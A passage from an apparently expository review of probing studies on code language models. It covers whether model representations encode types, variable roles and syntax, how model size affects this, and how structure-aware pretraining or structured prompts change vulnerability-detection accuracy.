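Probes trained on untyped Python also predicted argument types in Java, with a selectivity of 73 for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, so part of what they detect is common to both languages. The drop with misleading names shows that the vectors also reflect what a name suggests. Troshin and Chirkova's neutral renaming was a milder test because it removed a cue without adding a false one.

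### How variables behave

Another 2026 study tests a property that combines data flow with control flow. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probed five general-purpose models with 2 to 12 billion parameters for eleven "variable roles", which describe how a variable's value changes as a program runs. For example, `best` in this loop is a "most-wanted holder":

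```python
best = 0
for score in scores:
    if score > best:
        best = score
```

Without the condition, `best` would hold the latest score, which is a different role. To assign the correct role, the probe needs information about both where the value comes from and when the assignment runs.

Vasson and colleagues matched each variable that has a role with a similar one that lacks it. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a variable with the role ranks above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5. The five models averaged between 0.906 and 0.913. On a smaller set with neutral names, they still averaged between 0.878 and 0.887, compared with 0.723 for a classifier that used only character patterns in the code. The models' vectors therefore contain information about roles beyond these patterns. The role labels came from an automatic tool that missed about a third of the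 roles a human annotator found in a test sample.

A harder test edits the code so that a variable loses its role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, and the character-pattern classifier did so in 75%. But in yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The vectors reflect the change in behaviour, but the unchanged surrounding code still strongly affects the probes' decisions.

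The probes ranked the original above the edited version in only 50% to 59% of pairs when they read the vector at the variable's own position in the chosen statement, but in 79% to 92% when they read it at the end of the statement. A left-to-right model computes the vector for `best` in `best = score` before it reaches `score`, so that vector can't reflect the value being assigned. CodeBERT doesn't have this limitation. A probe that reads each token at its own position may therefore underestimate left-to-right models relative to CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT.

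Vasson and colleagues also tested whether the models rely on information about roles when they write code. They used sparse autoencoders to split the models' vectors into many separate features, then removed features associated with particular roles. In the largest model, this eliminated the role from the generated code in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Removing random features changed roles in working programs at a similar rate. The role information can be recovered, but these results are weak evidence that the models use it in the form the researchers identified.

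### Does size close the gap?

Structure is not consistently easier to recover from larger models. Troshin and Chirkova's probe predicted the depth of the syntax tree with an average error of 0.82 levels from the smaller PLBART and 0.85 from the larger one. For the smaller and larger CodeT5, the errors were 0.863 and 0.864. Ma and colleagues found no clear advantage on syntax for StarCoder and CodeLlama, and Anand and colleagues found that larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

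The newer studies found similar results. Models with 2 and 12 billion parameters scored almost the same on variable roles. CodeLlama scored slightly higher than SantaCoder on result types but was more easily misled by names. In both studies, the models differ in training data as well as size, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

None of these results shows whether model size narrows the gap between text-only and structure-aware training. Testing this would require probing both kinds of model at several sizes, with everything else matched. The closest evidence comes from task scores. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, hiding whole subtrees instead of random spans raised scores by an average of 4.5 points at 1 billion parameters and 5.4 points at 8 billion. The benefit did not shrink with size, though the larger models also trained on twice as much data.

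Li and colleagues compared small structure-aware models with much larger text-only ones after fine-tuning them all to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe functions, which is 50% for guessing:

| Model | Parameters | Structure in pretraining | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | None | 67.0 |
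| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | Data flow | 67.6 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | Syntax trees | 68.6 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | Control and data dependence | 71.3 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | None | 69.5 |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | None | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | None | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 billion | None | 70.5 |

PDBERT did about as well as a text-only model more than 250 times its size. The test set has only 646 vulnerable functions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1 point, so GraphCodeBERT's lead over CodeBERT is weak evidence of a real difference. PDBERT's 4.3-point lead over CodeBERT is more convincing, but PDBERT, unlike CodeBERT, was pretrained on C and C++. The larger models were also fine-tuned differently, by training only a small set of added weights. The result suggests that a well-chosen structural task can compensate for a model's small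 size on this problem, not that large models represent less structure.

### Putting structure into the prompt

Li and colleagues also gave structure to 12 text-only models as part of the prompt, with no further training. They asked each model whether a function was vulnerable and supplied the code alone, a tree flattened by UniXcoder's method, or a description of the data flow. The description would tell a model that the third `x` in `f` comes from the first and from the second. These are the balanced accuracies for six of the models, with the average for all 12:

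| Model | Code only | Flattened tree | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 45.70 | 47.86 | 51.40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33B | 56.39 | 34.01 | 61.44 |
| WizardCoder, 33B | 56.43 | 34.83 | 58.36 |
| Mistral, 7B | 54.16 | 40.55 | 40.33 |
| GPT-4 | 60.00 | 50.25 | 59.63 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 59.40 | 53.44 | 57.38 |
| Average of all 12 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 52.0 |

Flattened trees lowered the score for eight of the 12 models, often by a lot. Data flow raised the larger DeepSeek-Coder's score by 5 points but made no difference on average. When the prompt also included four solved examples, data flow changed the score by less than 1 point for every model except GPT-3.5, while the trees still lowered the score for ten of the 12.

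Li and colleagues suggest that added structure helps models that already understand the plain code and confuses weaker ones. This fits DeepSeek-Coder but not GPT-4 or GPT-4o Mini, which had the best scores on code alone and gained nothing from data flow in this test. Some of the scores with trees are far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models may have failed to give a clear yes or no after a long and unfamiliar input, in which case the scores would be weak evidence of how well they understood the code. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might handle these prompts better.

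The effect of the prompts on performance doesn't show what the models represent internally. If describing the data flow made no difference, the model may have already inferred it from the code or been unable to use the description. An improvement may mean that the model lacked the information, or that the description made the model use something it already represented. Unlike UniXcoder, which was pretrained on syntax trees, these models were not pretrained on such descriptions. In a left-to-right model, a description placed after the code also cannot change the vectors of the code tokens.
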